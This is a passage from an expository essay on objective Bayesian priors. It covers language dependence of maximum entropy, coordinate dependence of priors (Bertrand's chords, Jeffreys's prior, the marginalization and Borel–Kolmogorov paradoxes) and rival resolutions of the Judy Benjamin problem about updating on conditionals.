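They then try a weaker requirement, based on translation. A legitimate translation must preserve "and", "or" and "not" and create no new logical connections. Translating both "wet" and "cold" as "wintry" would fail, because it would make a wet, warm day impossible. A rule is *representation independent* if no legitimate translation changes its answers. They prove that such a rule is essentially entailment whenever the information contains no probabilities. Someone who knows only that T is true can conclude that S is true if T implies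 it and false if T excludes it. Otherwise they can conclude only that its probability is between 0 and 1.

Suppose a rule gives "colourful" a probability α, strictly between 0 and 1, when there is no evidence. "Colourful" can translate as "red", "blue" or "green", so each of these must also get α. But "colourful" can also translate as the single phrase "red, blue or green", so that phrase must get α as well. If an object can have only one colour, the probabilities of the three colours add up, so 3α = α, which is impossible because α is greater than zero. (If an object can have several colours, "red" and "blue but not red" lead to the same contradiction.) Using a range of probabilities instead doesn't help unless the range runs from 0 to 1. With a lower limit of .1, for example, the probabilities of eleven mutually exclusive colours would add up to more than 1.

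Halpern and Koller's third theorem is that representation independence rules out even a minimal assumption of independence by default. The assumption is that if all the evidence concerns one subject, events in that subject are independent of events in an unrelated one. A small case shows the conflict. Suppose someone knows that the first of two coins has a probability of heads between 1/3 and 2/3, and knows nothing about the second. If the coins are independent, the probability that they match is

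P(match) = P(H₁) · P(H₂) + (1 − P(H₁)) · (1 − P(H₂)),

where H₁ and H₂ stand for heads on each coin. This is an average of P(H₁) and 1 − P(H₁), weighted by the unknown P(H₂), so it must also be between 1/3 and 2/3.

We can now keep the first coin as it is and translate "the coins match" as "the next card is a spade". This is legitimate because either result of the coin can go with either kind of card. The evidence is only about the first coin, so it doesn't change, and a spade must have a probability of at least 1/3. But "the coins match" could equally be translated as "the next card is a heart", or a diamond, or a club. Each of the four suits would then need a probability of at least 1/3, which is impossible because the total would be more than 1.

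Some representation-independent rules go beyond deduction, but not usefully. One of Halpern and Koller's examples raises a lower bound from exactly 1/4 to 1/3 and otherwise adds nothing to the constraints. They had originally claimed a stronger theorem, which Manfred Jaeger disproved in 1996 with a rule of roughly this sort.

The colour argument only requires translating "colourful" as "red", and Halpern and Koller doubt that any reasonable definition of a legitimate translation could forbid that. They do give a reason to suspect that their own definition is too generous in other cases. In a language with names, it lets "x is honest" be translated as "x is honest, and so are these hundred named people". This is logically allowed because all hundred names might belong to one person. But "somebody is honest" then becomes a statement that implies all hundred are honest, and a sensible reasoner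 who learns this may well become more confident that the next person they meet is honest. A rule for choosing priors shouldn't ignore this difference.

So MaxEnt depends on the language because it goes beyond deduction in these ways. Any method that gives "colourful" a definite probability without evidence must also depend on the language, and so must any method that treats unrelated subjects as independent by default. Imprecise probability avoids this dependence, but only by accepting the wide ranges described earlier.

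### Paris's defence

Paris denies that the examples show any dependence on language. On his view, MaxEnt works on uninterpreted constraints. A list of six exclusive outcomes and a list of fourteen are different constraints, so they represent different states of knowledge, and it isn't odd that they lead to different answers. The answer of 1/14 for rolling a 1 looks absurd only because we know that the fourteen cells came from a symmetrical cube, and that fact isn't in the list.

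He supports this by reversing the example, using a solid with fourteen faces, numbered 1 to 14, about which nothing else is known. The natural answer is a probability of 1/14 for each face. Someone could sort the faces into six groups, with face 1 alone in its group, and apply MaxEnt to the groups. Face 1 would then get 1/6, and this time the list of six looks absurd. The formal problems are the same, and only the background knowledge has changed.

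Paris also shows how to fix the original example. If comparing the top face with the side faces is relevant, then so is the same comparison after any reshuffling of the numbers 1 to 6. Including all these comparisons gives every top face the same number of cells, and the probability of a 1 returns to 1/6.

This answer works well for the die, where almost everyone has the missing knowledge and agrees on it. It works less well for "colourful", because neither speaker in that example has a fact about the object to leave out. Someone who knows all four words and their definitions can apply MaxEnt to "colourful" alone or to the three colours. Their knowledge is the same both times, so stating all of it doesn't tell them which words to treat as basic. If they add the definition of "colourful" as a constraint, MaxEnt gives 7/8, but they could also add definitions that split up "not colourful", such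 as "transparent, grey or white", and get a different number.

Paris accepts part of this. He says that our inability to write down everything we know is a serious objection to using MaxEnt in everyday life, and he admits that only a "gut feeling" tells him that facts about his dog are irrelevant to the throw of the solid. He thinks the user must judge what is relevant, and that a user who gets a silly answer shouldn't blame MaxEnt. This defends MaxEnt as mathematics, but the user now has to do much of what we wanted a rule of rational belief to do.

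### Language as evidence

Williamson accepts that belief depends on language and argues that it should. Languages evolve to help people represent the world and reason about it efficiently, so a person's language provides implicit evidence about the world. He traces his third norm's reliance on language to John Maynard Keynes's suggestion that people should spread belief evenly only over possibilities that can't be divided further.

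The bird example fits this quite well. English has the words "bird" and "fly" because both are useful in many other contexts, whereas somebody put together the phrase "flying bird" for the purpose. That is some reason to prefer the first description. The colour words are much harder to interpret as evidence. People may have many words for colours because they trade in dyes or have to match paint. Their vocabulary shows that differences between colours matter to them, but not that 1,023 objects in every 1,024 are colourful. Efficient languages often make fine distinctions among rare things, as medical vocabulary does with rare diseases.

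Halpern and Koller make the same point with two agents whose vocabularies come from their sensors. One can detect temperature and motion, and the other colour and distance, so it's reasonable for them to divide up the world differently. Suppose both can talk about the distance to a certain tree, and neither has made any observations yet. If vocabulary affects belief, they may start with different opinions about how far away the tree is. They would also have to change those opinions if they swapped sensors, still without having observed anything.

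A defender could say that whoever fitted the sensors knew something about the surroundings, and perhaps chose a distance sensor because the trees there are far apart. The choice of sensors would then be evidence, but it should affect an agent's beliefs through what it suggests about the designer's reasons, and two agents who both know who has which sensor, and why, should agree about the tree. Williamson's argument gives people a reason to look for clues in their language, but it doesn't support letting the number of words they have determine the probability.

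### Choosing which translations to respect

Halpern and Koller propose a compromise. They agree that a language can carry information about the assumptions of the person who chose it, and they point out that machine learning researchers have long regarded some bias of this sort as unavoidable in learning from evidence. But a person usually has several reasonable ways to describe a problem, and can ask for the same answer across just those descriptions. For example, they may want the answer to stay the same when "colourful" is replaced by "red, blue or green", but not care whether it changes when "red" is replaced by "sparrow".

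Choosing a language for MaxEnt amounts to choosing a prior, because MaxEnt starts from a uniform distribution over the possibilities that the language distinguishes. Halpern and Koller show that relative-entropy updating gives equivalent answers under every legitimate translation, provided that the priors match in the two languages. For example, if the person whose terms are "bird" and "flying bird" starts by giving flying and flightless birds 1/4 each and everything else 1/2, then learning that 90% of birds fly changes their probability of "bird" to .409, exactly as in the other language. The disagreement came entirely from the uniform priors. MaxEnt gives equivalent answers after a translation only when those priors match, for instance when the translation splits every possibility into the same number of parts. Grünwald makes a similar point about the weights from which MaxEnt starts. Someone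 whose only word is "colourful" also gets 7/8 if they count that possibility seven times.

A person can therefore choose which translations to respect and look for priors that match under all of them. There may be no single prior that does, but a set of priors can. The person then updates every prior in the set by relative entropy and keeps the conclusions that hold under all of them. If the person insists on respecting every legitimate translation, the set has to include every prior that rules nothing out, and the only conclusions left are those that follow by entailment.

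A smaller set of priors can preserve independence by default. Suppose the vocabulary is divided into words about colour and words about animals, and the set contains every prior that makes the two subjects independent. If the evidence gives the object a .7 probability of being colourful and a .2 probability of being a bird, all the updated distributions give "colourful bird" a probability of .14. The probability is still .14 if "colourful" becomes "red, blue or green", because the new words are also about colour. If "colourful" becomes "nocturnal", which belongs with the animal words, the probability can be anything from 0 to .2.

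The method makes the user's assumptions explicit, which neither Paris's defence nor Williamson's does. Someone still has to divide the vocabulary into subjects and decide which translations count as reasonable. With no evidence about the unseen object, this set of priors allows any probability of "colourful" from 0 to 1. To get a single number, the user would have to choose one prior. That choice is even harder for a continuous quantity such as a length, which has no indivisible possibilities to count.

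## Why the answer depends on the coordinates

The principle of indifference gives equal probability to possibilities that the evidence doesn't distinguish. For a continuous quantity, this usually means giving equal probability to intervals of equal length. Without constraints, MaxEnt does the same, because the uniform density has the greatest entropy on an interval. But intervals of equal length on one scale may differ in length on another.

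Suppose a factory makes cubes with sides between 0 and 1 foot, and three people with the same information about it estimate the probability that a cube's side is below 1/2 foot. The first treats the side length as uniform and gets 1/2. The second treats the area of a face as uniform and gets 1/4, because a cube with a side of 1/2 foot has a face area of 1/4 square foot. The third treats the volume as uniform and gets 1/8, because the same cube has a volume of 1/8 cubic foot.

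### How a change of coordinates alters entropy

The entropy of a density p(x) is

h(x) = −∫ p(x) log p(x) dx.

Now let y = g(x), where g is smooth and increasing. A short interval of length dx becomes one of length g′(x)dx and keeps its probability, so the density of y is p(x)/g′(x). Putting this into the definition gives

h(y) = h(x) + ∫ p(x) log g′(x) dx.

The extra term is the average of log g′(x), which generally depends on p, so maximising h(y) is different from maximising h(x). A linear change, such as feet to metres, doesn't affect which distribution has the maximum entropy, because g′ is constant. For the cube, the volume is the side cubed, so g′ is three times the side squared. The entropies in nats are as follows.

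| Distribution | Entropy, using the side | Entropy, using the volume |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform side | 0 | −0.90 |
| Uniform volume | −0.43 | 0 |

Each distribution has the greatest entropy in its own coordinate. (Negative values are possible because a density can exceed 1.)

### The background measure

The standard repair is to maximise

−∫ p(x) log( p(x)/m(x) ) dx,

where m is a *background measure* that sets how much weight each part of the scale has before any constraints apply. A change of coordinates divides both p and m by g′(x), so their ratio stays the same, and so does the answer.

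But without constraints the answer is m itself, scaled to a total of 1. To apply the method to the cubes, we must first decide whether m is uniform in the side or in the volume, which was the original question. The choice can still matter when there is evidence. If the expected side is half a foot, the probability of a side below a tenth of a foot is .100 when m is uniform in the side and .017 when it is uniform in the volume.

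The choice of m plays the same role for continuous quantities as the choice of language does for discrete ones. It also arises for the weights of a neural network, which engineers can rescale without changing what the network computes. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, concludes that MaxEnt is an objective procedure only if m represents ignorance in some meaningful way.

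### Jaynes's transformation groups

Jaynes looked for m in the symmetries of a problem. His rule was that a person with the same knowledge in two problems must assign the same probabilities in both. A *transformation group* is a set of changes, such as all changes of scale, that turn a problem into an equivalent one. If someone knows nothing about the scale of a positive quantity s, multiplying it by any number a should leave their density unchanged:

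f(s) = a · f(as).

The only solutions are multiples of 1/s, which make the logarithm of s uniform. Starting from the side or the volume then gives the same prior, because the logarithm of the volume is three times the logarithm of the side.

The 1/s prior doesn't give a probability for the cubes, though, because the integral of 1/s from 0 to 1 is infinite, so no constant makes the total probability 1. Statisticians call such a prior *improper*. Setting a smallest possible side makes it proper, but the probability of a side below 1/2 foot then depends on the minimum chosen. It is .85 if the minimum is a hundredth of a foot and .95 if it is a millionth. Besides, someone who knows that no side exceeds 1 foot already knows something about the scale.

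### Bertrand's chords

In 1889 the mathematician Joseph Bertrand found three answers for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle inscribed in it. A chord is longer than the side if it passes within half a radius of the centre.

| What is uniform | When the chord is long | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Distance of the chord from the centre | The distance is below half the radius | 1/2 |
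| Positions of the two endpoints | With one end fixed, the other falls in the opposite third of the circle | 1/3 |
| Position of the midpoint within the circle | The midpoint falls in an inner circle with a quarter of the area | 1/4 |

In *The Well-Posed Problem*, Jaynes (1973) pictured someone tossing long straws onto a circle on the floor. The question doesn't give the circle's size or exact position, so if it has an answer, that answer can't depend on them.

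First, the answer should not depend on the circle's size. Let F(r) be the probability that a chord passes within a distance r of the centre of a circle of radius 1. The straws that cross a smaller circle of radius a, with the same centre, should be distributed across it just as all the straws are across the large one. Then F(ab) = F(a) · F(b), so F(r) must be r^q for some positive q. This rules out the answer of 1/3, which comes from uniform endpoints, because they give F(r) = (2/π) arcsin r, which is not a power of r. A long chord has probability (1/2)^q, so q = 1 and q = 2 give the other two answers, 1/2 and 1/4.

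Jaynes chose between them by considering a small shift in the circle's position. Most straws that crossed the circle before the shift still cross it afterwards, and each defines a chord in both positions. He showed that the two sets of chords get matching probabilities only if q = 1, which makes the answer 1/2. He and Charles Tyler then tossed broom straws from a standing position at a five-inch circle, and the lengths of 128 chords fitted the prediction closely. Jaynes argued that this fit was to be expected, since producing any other distribution would require enough skill to make the straws fall differently across neighbouring circles.

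Drory (2015) objects that these symmetries lead to different equations depending on how one imagines the chords are chosen, and that each of Bertrand's answers satisfies some version of the equations. One of Drory's alternatives is to fix each straw to a dart and throw the dart. Suppose the darts land evenly over the floor, the straws point in random directions, and we count only darts that land inside the circle. The probability of a long chord is then the same for circles of every size and position, yet it is 1/3 + √3/(2π), or about .61. Jaynes's argument from position fails here because a dart inside one circle may be outside its neighbour, so the same straw may count for only one of them.

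I think Jaynes solved the problem of tossed straws, but his solution relies partly on facts about tossing. Bertrand's question doesn't mention straws, and someone who doesn't know how the chords arise has no reason to prefer straws to darts. Maximising entropy doesn't help either, because the distribution in each row of the table maximises entropy in its own coordinates. Shackel and Rowbottom argue that the paradox undermines MaxEnt even on the assumptions most favourable to it.

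Jaynes admitted that he couldn't apply the method to every problem. One example is a mixture of water and wine that is known to be at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 if the proportion of wine is uniformly distributed, but 1/3 if the ratio of water to wine is uniformly distributed. Jaynes thought the problem left so much unspecified that no distribution could satisfy all the symmetries.

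### Jeffreys's prior

According to Berger (2025), statisticians working with the normal distribution in the 19th century had already met this problem. Some assumed a constant prior for the standard deviation σ, others for σ², 1/σ² or log σ, and each choice led to a different posterior for the mean.

The geophysicist Harold Jeffreys proposed a rule that gives the same prior in every parametrization. It uses the *Fisher information* I(θ), the average squared slope of the log-likelihood, which measures how well the planned data can distinguish neighbouring values of θ. Jeffreys made the prior density proportional to √I(θ). If φ is another coordinate for the same quantity, the chain rule gives

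I(φ) = I(θ) · (dθ/dφ)².

Taking square roots gives √I(φ) |dφ| = √I(θ) |dθ|, so people who use θ and people who use φ assign the same probability to the same event.

A drawback of Jeffreys' prior, which is proportional to the square root of the Fisher information, is that it depends on the experiment. Let θ be a coin's chance of tails. For ten tosses, the Fisher information is 10/(θ(1 − θ)). For a plan to toss until the first tail, it is 1/(θ²(1 − θ)), which puts more of the prior near zero. Suppose that under either plan the result is nine heads and then a tail. The likelihood is θ(1 − θ)⁹ in both cases, but the probability of a tail on the next toss is .136 under the first plan and .095 under the second.

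In 1979 Seidenfeld argued that rules of this kind conflict with conditioning, as the coin example illustrates. An experimenter who changes plan before the first toss learns nothing about the coin, so conditioning leaves their beliefs about it unchanged, while Jeffreys's rule gives them a new prior. If they carry out both plans in turn, the rule also gives one prior for the first experiment and another for the two combined. They can avoid the conflict by keeping their original prior, but then they need a reason why the first experiment they thought of should determine what they believe about the coin.

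The rule can also favour values that scientists have reason to doubt. *Use of Jeffreys prior in estimating climate sensitivity* (2015) discusses a researcher who consistently produced low estimates of how strongly the climate responds to carbon dioxide. A correspondent pointed out that the researcher's Jeffreys prior peaked at zero, which is physically implausible. The reply was that there is no reason to expect the Jeffreys prior to be a good idea in any particular case.

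### The marginalization paradox

Improper priors cause a further problem, which Dawid, Stone and Zidek (1973), in *Marginalization paradoxes in Bayesian and structural inference*, analysed at length. A simple case appears in a later comment by Stone, Dawid and Zidek, in *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*

Two statisticians, B1 and B2, want to know θ, the ratio between the average lifetimes of two kinds of component. Someone times one component of each kind on the same uncalibrated clock and gets readings x and y. Given θ and an unknown scale factor φ for the clock, the readings have the density

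θφ² exp(−φ(θx + y)).

B1 sees both readings and assumes a uniform prior for φ from zero to infinity, which is improper. Integrating over φ gives a posterior for θ proportional to

π(θ) · θ/(θ + z)³,

where π is the prior for θ and z is the ratio y/x. Only z matters, so B1 apparently needed nothing else. B2 sees only z, whose distribution doesn't depend on the clock, and gets a posterior proportional to

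π(θ) · θ/(θ + z)².

If θ is equally likely to be 1 or 4, and z turns out to be 1, B1 gives θ = 1 a probability of .80 and B2 gives it .61.

Jaynes replied that an improper prior has meaning only as the limit of a sequence of proper ones, and that B1 and B2 were using different information. His reply has some merit. With a proper prior for φ, B1's posterior depends on x as well as z, so B1 has information that B2 doesn't. The apparent contradiction arises because x drops out of the formula in the limit.

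Stone and colleagues therefore examine the limit. They give φ the proper prior λe^(−λφ), which becomes flatter as λ approaches zero, and B1's posterior becomes proportional to

π(θ) · θ/(λ + x(θ + z))³.

For any fixed x, this approaches B1's original answer as λ shrinks. But a smaller λ also makes larger values of φ more likely, so B1 expects smaller readings. The ratio x/λ has the same distribution for every λ, so shrinking λ doesn't make the data any more likely to fall where the approximation is good. Stone and colleagues offer to bet against B1 on simulated values of θ and z. In the example above, θ would be 1 in about 61% of the cases with z near 1, so B1 would lose money by betting at 80%.

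Wallstrom traces the disagreement to the choice of limit. Jaynes fixed the data and then let the priors approach the improper one. Mervyn Stone's alternative, a *probability limit*, requires the approximation to be good on average over the data expected under each proper prior. Wallstrom shows that posteriors defined this way avoid the paradox. Replacing the uniform prior for φ with 1/φ, the prior that follows from Jaynes's scale symmetry, makes B1 agree with B2, and the probability limit exists for this prior.

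This fixes Jaynes's approach for simple problems about a location or a scale, the most common uses of improper priors. For harder problems, such as estimating how several quantities vary together, Wallstrom finds that the limits apparently don't exist for the priors the symmetries suggest. Eaton and Freedman (2004), in *Dutch book against some `objective' priors*, construct bets that are certain to lose money for anyone who uses a frequently recommended prior of this sort.

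### The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox

Coordinates can matter even when everyone agrees on the prior. Suppose an object is equally likely to be anywhere on a globe, and someone learns that it lies exactly on a certain great circle through the poles. This event had probability zero, so it is impossible to divide by its probability. The usual substitute is to condition on a thin region around the circle and let its width shrink. The probability that the object is within 30 degrees of the equator is then 1/3 if the region is a strip of constant width, but 1/2 if the region is bounded by lines of longitude and so narrows towards the poles.

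Trésor and Lukashchuk (2025), in *A resolution of the Borel–Kolmogorov Paradox via the Maximum Entropy Principle*, add a metric, a rule for measuring distances between possibilities. They minimise relative entropy from the prior while limiting the average squared distance from the circle, then shrink that limit to zero. At each stage the density is the prior multiplied by e^(−ad²), where d is the distance from the circle (capped at some maximum) and a grows as the constraint tightens. When the process converges, the metric determines a unique answer. Measuring distance on the globe's surface gives 1/3, while measuring it on a flat map of latitude and longitude gives 1/2.

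The title overstates the method, since someone still has to choose the metric, as Trésor and Lukashchuk acknowledge. Klaus Mosegaard and Albert Tarantola had already proposed conditioning on all points within a small distance of the set, which in ordinary cases gives the same answer for the same metric, so the uniqueness does not come from MaxEnt. Minimising relative entropy mainly makes the calculation easier, because each stage has a smooth density that standard software can sample.

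The more useful proposal is to choose the metric based on how an instrument makes errors. Trésor and Lukashchuk simulated an object's orientation 2,000 times at each of several noise levels, with one angle known almost exactly. A metric that matched the instrument that measured that angle produced 90% intervals with about the right coverage, while the wrong metric could produce badly calibrated ones. They then tried the method on directions of the ancient magnetic field recorded in rocks, where researchers disagree about the right geometry. Metrics that accounted for the sphere's curvature predicted held-out measurements better than a flat one at 7 of 11 sites, but the average improvement was small.

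## The Judy Benjamin problem

Relative-entropy updating can give a strange answer even when everyone agrees on the language, the coordinates and the prior. The best-known example is a story that the philosopher Bas van Fraassen published in 1981, whose heroine comes from the film *Private Benjamin*. Judy Benjamin and her Blue Army platoon get lost during war games. Half of the area is Blue territory and half is Red, and each half is divided into a Headquarters Company area and a Second Company area. The platoon landed near the centre, so Judy gives each quadrant a probability of 1/4. She describes her surroundings by radio to an officer at headquarters. Before the radio fails, he replies that he can't be sure where she is, but that *if* she is in Red territory, the odds are 3 to 1 that she is in the Headquarters Company area.

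Van Fraassen asked what this should do to Judy's probability of being in friendly Blue territory. Grove and Halpern report in *Probability Update* (2013, first presented in 1997) that the seminar and conference audiences he surveyed overwhelmingly thought it should stay at 1/2. Red Headquarters would then have a probability of 3/8, Red Second Company 1/8, and each Blue quadrant 1/4. Relative-entropy updating instead raises Blue to about .533.

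### Why Blue rises

Let r be Judy's new probability for Red. The officer's odds fix the new probabilities within Red at 3/4 and 1/4, where both used to be 1/2. The relative entropy between the new and old probabilities within Red is therefore

D = ¾ log(¾ / ½) + ¼ log(¼ / ½) ≈ 0.131 nats.

The two Blue quadrants keep their old proportions, because changing them would only add to the total. Splitting the sum as in the proof of Jeffrey's rule, the relative entropy of the whole distribution from the prior is

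r log(r / ½) + (1 − r) log((1 − r) / ½) + rD.

Setting the derivative with respect to r to zero gives

log( r / (1 − r) ) + D = 0, so r / (1 − r) = e^(−D) ≈ 0.877.

The probability of Red falls to .467 and that of Blue rises to .533. If the prior odds were unequal, the update would multiply the odds of Red to Blue by the same factor. The same kind of update would make a language model less likely to open a text in a certain way if training constrained only what follows that opening.

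The last term in the sum, rD, causes the shift. It multiplies D, the divergence within Red, by the probability of Red, so Judy can lower the sum by moving some probability to Blue. The entropies also explain the shift. Once the odds within Red are 3 to 1, the entropy there is 0.562 nats, and e^0.562 is about 1.75. MaxEnt therefore weights Red as if it had 1.75 equally likely quadrants, while Blue still has two.

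D is positive for any odds except 1 to 1, whichever area they favour. Blue rises to .591 if the odds are 9 to 1, and to .654 if they are 99 to 1. If the officer is certain, D is log 2, which halves the odds of Red to Blue and raises Blue to 2/3. Judy can work this out before she turns on the radio, so this is a case of deceptive updating. Van Fraassen joked that the danger of being near the enemy's headquarters was leading her to "indulge in wishful thinking".

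### When the officer is certain

The intuitive answer also faces an objection, which van Fraassen credited to Peter Williams. Suppose the officer is certain that if Judy is in Red territory, she is in the Headquarters area. Telling her this seems equivalent to telling her that she isn't in Red Second Company, which is an event in her original space, so she can condition on it. Three equally likely quadrants remain, two of them Blue, so the probability of Blue is 2/3. If that probability should stay at 1/2 even when the officer gives odds of a million to one, it has to jump to 2/3 when he becomes certain. Van Fraassen concluded that the intuitive answer was wrong.

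That argument supports some rise in Blue but doesn't single out .533. In 1986 van Fraassen, R. I. G. Hughes and Gilbert Harman described two other measures of distance between distributions that also agree with conditioning and Jeffrey's rule, and each gives Judy a different answer. In *Learning From Conditionals* (2019), Eva, Hartmann and Rafiee Rad extend the point to the f-divergences, an infinite family that includes relative entropy. Their formulas give the following probabilities for Blue.

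| Measure that Judy minimises | Odds of 3 to 1 | Odds of 99 to 1 | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hellinger distance | .517 | .625 | .667 |
| Relative entropy | .533 | .654 | .667 |
| Chi-squared divergence | .556 | .662 | .667 |
| Inverse relative entropy | .500 | .500 | .667 |

Hellinger distance compares the square roots of the probabilities, and the chi-squared divergence uses squared differences. Inverse relative entropy swaps the old and new distributions in the relative entropy formula. Relative entropy, Hellinger distance and the chi-squared divergence raise the probability of Blue for every message except even odds. To prefer relative entropy, Judy would need an argument from axioms such as those of Shore and Johnson or of Trésor and colleagues, and those axioms are no more obvious than the intuition that Blue should stay at 1/2.

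### What headquarters believes

Grove and Halpern use conditioning to defend the intuitive answer. When the officer makes his statement, Judy still considers the two Red areas equally likely, so the statement doesn't describe her beliefs. They therefore treat it as a report of what headquarters believes, not an instruction to Judy to change her mind.

Judy then needs a space that includes the possible beliefs of headquarters. Let a, b and c be the probabilities that headquarters gives to Red Headquarters, Red Second Company and the first Blue quadrant, with the rest going to the second Blue quadrant. Judy doesn't know these numbers, so she puts a uniform prior over all possible triples. The message is now the event that a/(a + b) is very close to 3/4.

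Grove and Halpern calculate the prior probability that headquarters' figure for Blue is below p and its figure for the Headquarters area, given Red, is below q. The result is

q · p²(3 − 2p).

This is a product of one factor for each quantity, so the two are independent. Hearing q therefore doesn't change the density of headquarters' figure for Blue, which remains 6p(1 − p), with a mean of 1/2. If Judy trusts headquarters and takes the mean as her own probability, her probability for Blue stays at 1/2 whatever odds the officer gives. Seidenfeld had presented a closely related analysis in lectures.

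The calculation relies on five assumptions:

1. Headquarters' opinion is a probability distribution over the four quadrants.
2. Judy's prior over these distributions is uniform in a, b and c.
3. Headquarters would have reported its odds within Red whatever they were, would have reported nothing else, and has reported them correctly.
4. The reported figure is accurate to within some small margin, so that the message has a positive probability and Judy can condition on it.
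5. Judy's own probabilities are always the average of those she thinks headquarters might have.

The fourth assumption covers the case where the officer is certain. Under this assumption, he reports that headquarters' probability for the Headquarters area, given Red, is somewhere between 1 and a number slightly below 1. Judy hasn't learned that Red Second Company is impossible, so she has no reason to move her probability for Blue to 2/3.

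The second assumption brings back the problem of coordinates. Grove and Halpern acknowledge that a prior uniform in a, b and c is not uniform in their squares. It is also not uniform in the probability of Red and the two conditional probabilities of being in a Headquarters area. This matters less than it might. The prior based on conditional probabilities also keeps Blue at 1/2. The one based on squares starts Blue at 3/7, which doesn't fit the story, but the message still doesn't change it. To keep Blue's probability unchanged, Judy needs headquarters' odds within Red to be independent of its probability for Red, and many priors have this property.

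Whether they are independent depends on how headquarters got its odds. Suppose it also began with a probability of 1/4 for each quadrant and has learned only what Judy described. For its odds to be 3 to 1, the description must be three times as likely to come from Red Headquarters as from Red Second Company. The answer then depends on how likely the same description is to come from Blue territory.

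| Relative likelihood in Red Headquarters | In Red Second Company | In each Blue quadrant | Probability of Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | .600 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | .500 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | .333 |

The probability of Blue should rise if Judy mentioned something unusual only in Red Second Company, and fall sharply if she mentioned something typical only of Red Headquarters. The officer would quote the same odds in every case, just as the jailer could give Abe the same name under different policies. For .533 to be correct, the likelihood in each Blue quadrant would have to be 2.28 on this scale, and the story gives no reason to choose that number. If Judy can't tell how typical her description is of Blue territory, 1/2 is a reasonable default, but a rule that uses only the odds can't be right in all three cases.

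### Updating without changing the probability of Red

Douven and Romeijn, in *A new resolution of the Judy Benjamin problem*, also keep Blue at 1/2, but in the original space. They first attack the argument from certainty with an example about two sisters, Sarah and Marian, who plan to have drinks at a hotel at sunset. Sarah thinks it might rain but expects that they could sit inside. Marian learns that a wedding party will occupy the inside area if it rains, and tells Sarah that they couldn't have their drinks in that case. Sarah now rules out having drinks if it rains, but she has no reason to think rain less likely.

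Conditioning on "it won't both rain and be possible to have drinks" would make her think rain much less likely. If she began with a probability of 1/2 for rain and .9 for drinks in any weather, her probability of rain would fall to about .09. So learning "if A, then B" can't always be the same as learning that "A and not B" is false, even when the speaker is certain.

For cases like these, Douven and Romeijn use the philosopher Richard Bradley's rule of *Adams conditioning*. Judy changes her probabilities within Red but keeps her probability for Red and all proportions inside Blue, Red Headquarters and Red Second Company. This is the same as applying Jeffrey's rule to those three cells with new probabilities of 1/2, 3/8 and 1/8, so Judy doesn't need a new kind of update if she treats "Red stays at 1/2" as part of her evidence. Eva and colleagues suggest that the officer's opening remark,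 that he can't be sure where she is, might convey this. They prove that once Judy adds this constraint, minimising any f-divergence gives the intuitive answer. A defender of relative entropy can use this result, but the method then gives 1/2 for Red only because Judy supplied that value as a constraint.

Inverse relative entropy gives 1/2 without the extra constraint. With the old and new distributions swapped, the sum that Judy minimises becomes

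½ log(½ / r) + ½ log(½ / (1 − r)) + ½ D′,

where D′ is the inverse relative entropy within Red. The last term now carries the *old* probability of Red, so Judy can't reduce it by changing r, and the first two terms are smallest when r is 1/2.

Eva and colleagues argue for this rule on grounds of accuracy. Among the distributions that satisfy the constraint, the one that minimises inverse relative entropy has the smallest expected logarithmic loss, as judged by the person's old probabilities. Inverse relative entropy is also the only f-divergence that can be derived this way from a strictly proper score, meaning a score under which people always expect their own probabilities to do best.

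The argument has two difficulties. First, the person judges accuracy by probabilities they now know to be wrong about the odds within Red. Second, if the officer is certain, every acceptable distribution assigns probability zero to a quadrant that previously had probability 1/4, so the expected loss is infinite for all of them. Eva and colleagues hold that Judy should condition in that case, which brings back the jump to 2/3 that led van Fraassen to reject the intuitive answer.

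They answer Sarah's case differently. She has learned that something will keep the sisters from sitting inside, and she considers this independent of the rain. If she adds the wedding party to her probability space and conditions on it as well, her probability for rain doesn't change.

McNamara (2024), in *Learning ‘If’*, removes the jump by enlarging the space differently. Each possibility is an ordered list of all four quadrants, as if drawn from an urn without replacement. Judy is in the first quadrant on the list. "If Red, then Headquarters" is true if the first Red quadrant on the list is the Headquarters one. When Judy is in Blue territory, this holds for half of the lists, so the conditional starts at probability 1/2 and is independent of whether she is in Red.

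If Judy becomes certain of the conditional, she rules out Red Second Company and half of the lists that begin with a Blue quadrant. Red and Blue lose equal probability, so Blue stays at 1/2. Blue also stays at 1/2 if she raises the conditional to 3/4 by Jeffrey's rule. McNamara proves that the result always matches Adams conditioning. The difficulty is explaining what makes the conditional true or false when Judy is in Blue territory, because no fact about her position determines which Red quadrant comes first on the list.

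### When the "if" part should become more or less likely

In other cases, a person who learns a conditional should revise the probability of the "if" clause. Douven and Romeijn describe a jeweller who has been robbed and shot. Kate thinks that Henry may be the robber but strongly doubts that he could shoot anyone. An inspector tells her that if Henry robbed the jeweller, he also shot him. Kate reasonably becomes more confident that Henry wasn't the robber. Adams conditioning would leave her probability that Henry was the robber unchanged and raise her probability that he was the gunman.

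Douven and Romeijn handle this with a version of Hellinger distance that weights each possibility by how reluctant a person is to change its probability. In one example, someone gives the "if" part a probability of .8 and the "then" part .2, and learns that the odds of the "then" part given the "if" part are 3 to 1. The probability of the "if" part falls to .71 with equal weights, but to .28 or .13 if the person is more attached to their view of the "then" part. Douven and Romeijn don't say where the weights come from, and suggest that choosing them may be a matter of skill.

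Eva and colleagues want a single update rule, so they build the differences between cases into the constraints. In their example, a scientist named Lena learns that a hypothesis makes some experimental result much more likely than she had thought. If she already expects the result, the hypothesis gains credibility. If she expects the opposite, it loses credibility, and if she has no opinion about the result, her confidence in it stays the same. In their view, anyone who learns that B is more likely given A than they had thought should require A's probability to rise if B's prior was above 1/2, fall if it was below, and stay the same if it was exactly 1/2. They then minimise inverse relative entropy under that requirement. Judy thought it equally likely that she was in a Headquarters or a Second Company area, so the probability of Red stays at 1/2.

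*Bayesians Still Don’t Learn from Conditionals* (Günther and Trpin, 2022) replies with cases in which this strategy fails. In one, Bob knows that his friend Laura often performs a rain dance, and he learns that she will do one tomorrow if it's sunny. Bob already expected a dance, so the strategy makes him more confident of sunshine. Similarly, if Judy had begun with a probability of .6 for being in a Headquarters area, the same radio message would make her more confident that she was in Red territory, although it gives her no more information about that than in the original case. Günther and Trpin think the strategy suits conditionals that express evidence, like Lena's, but not those about causes, such as "if it rains, they will cancel the match".

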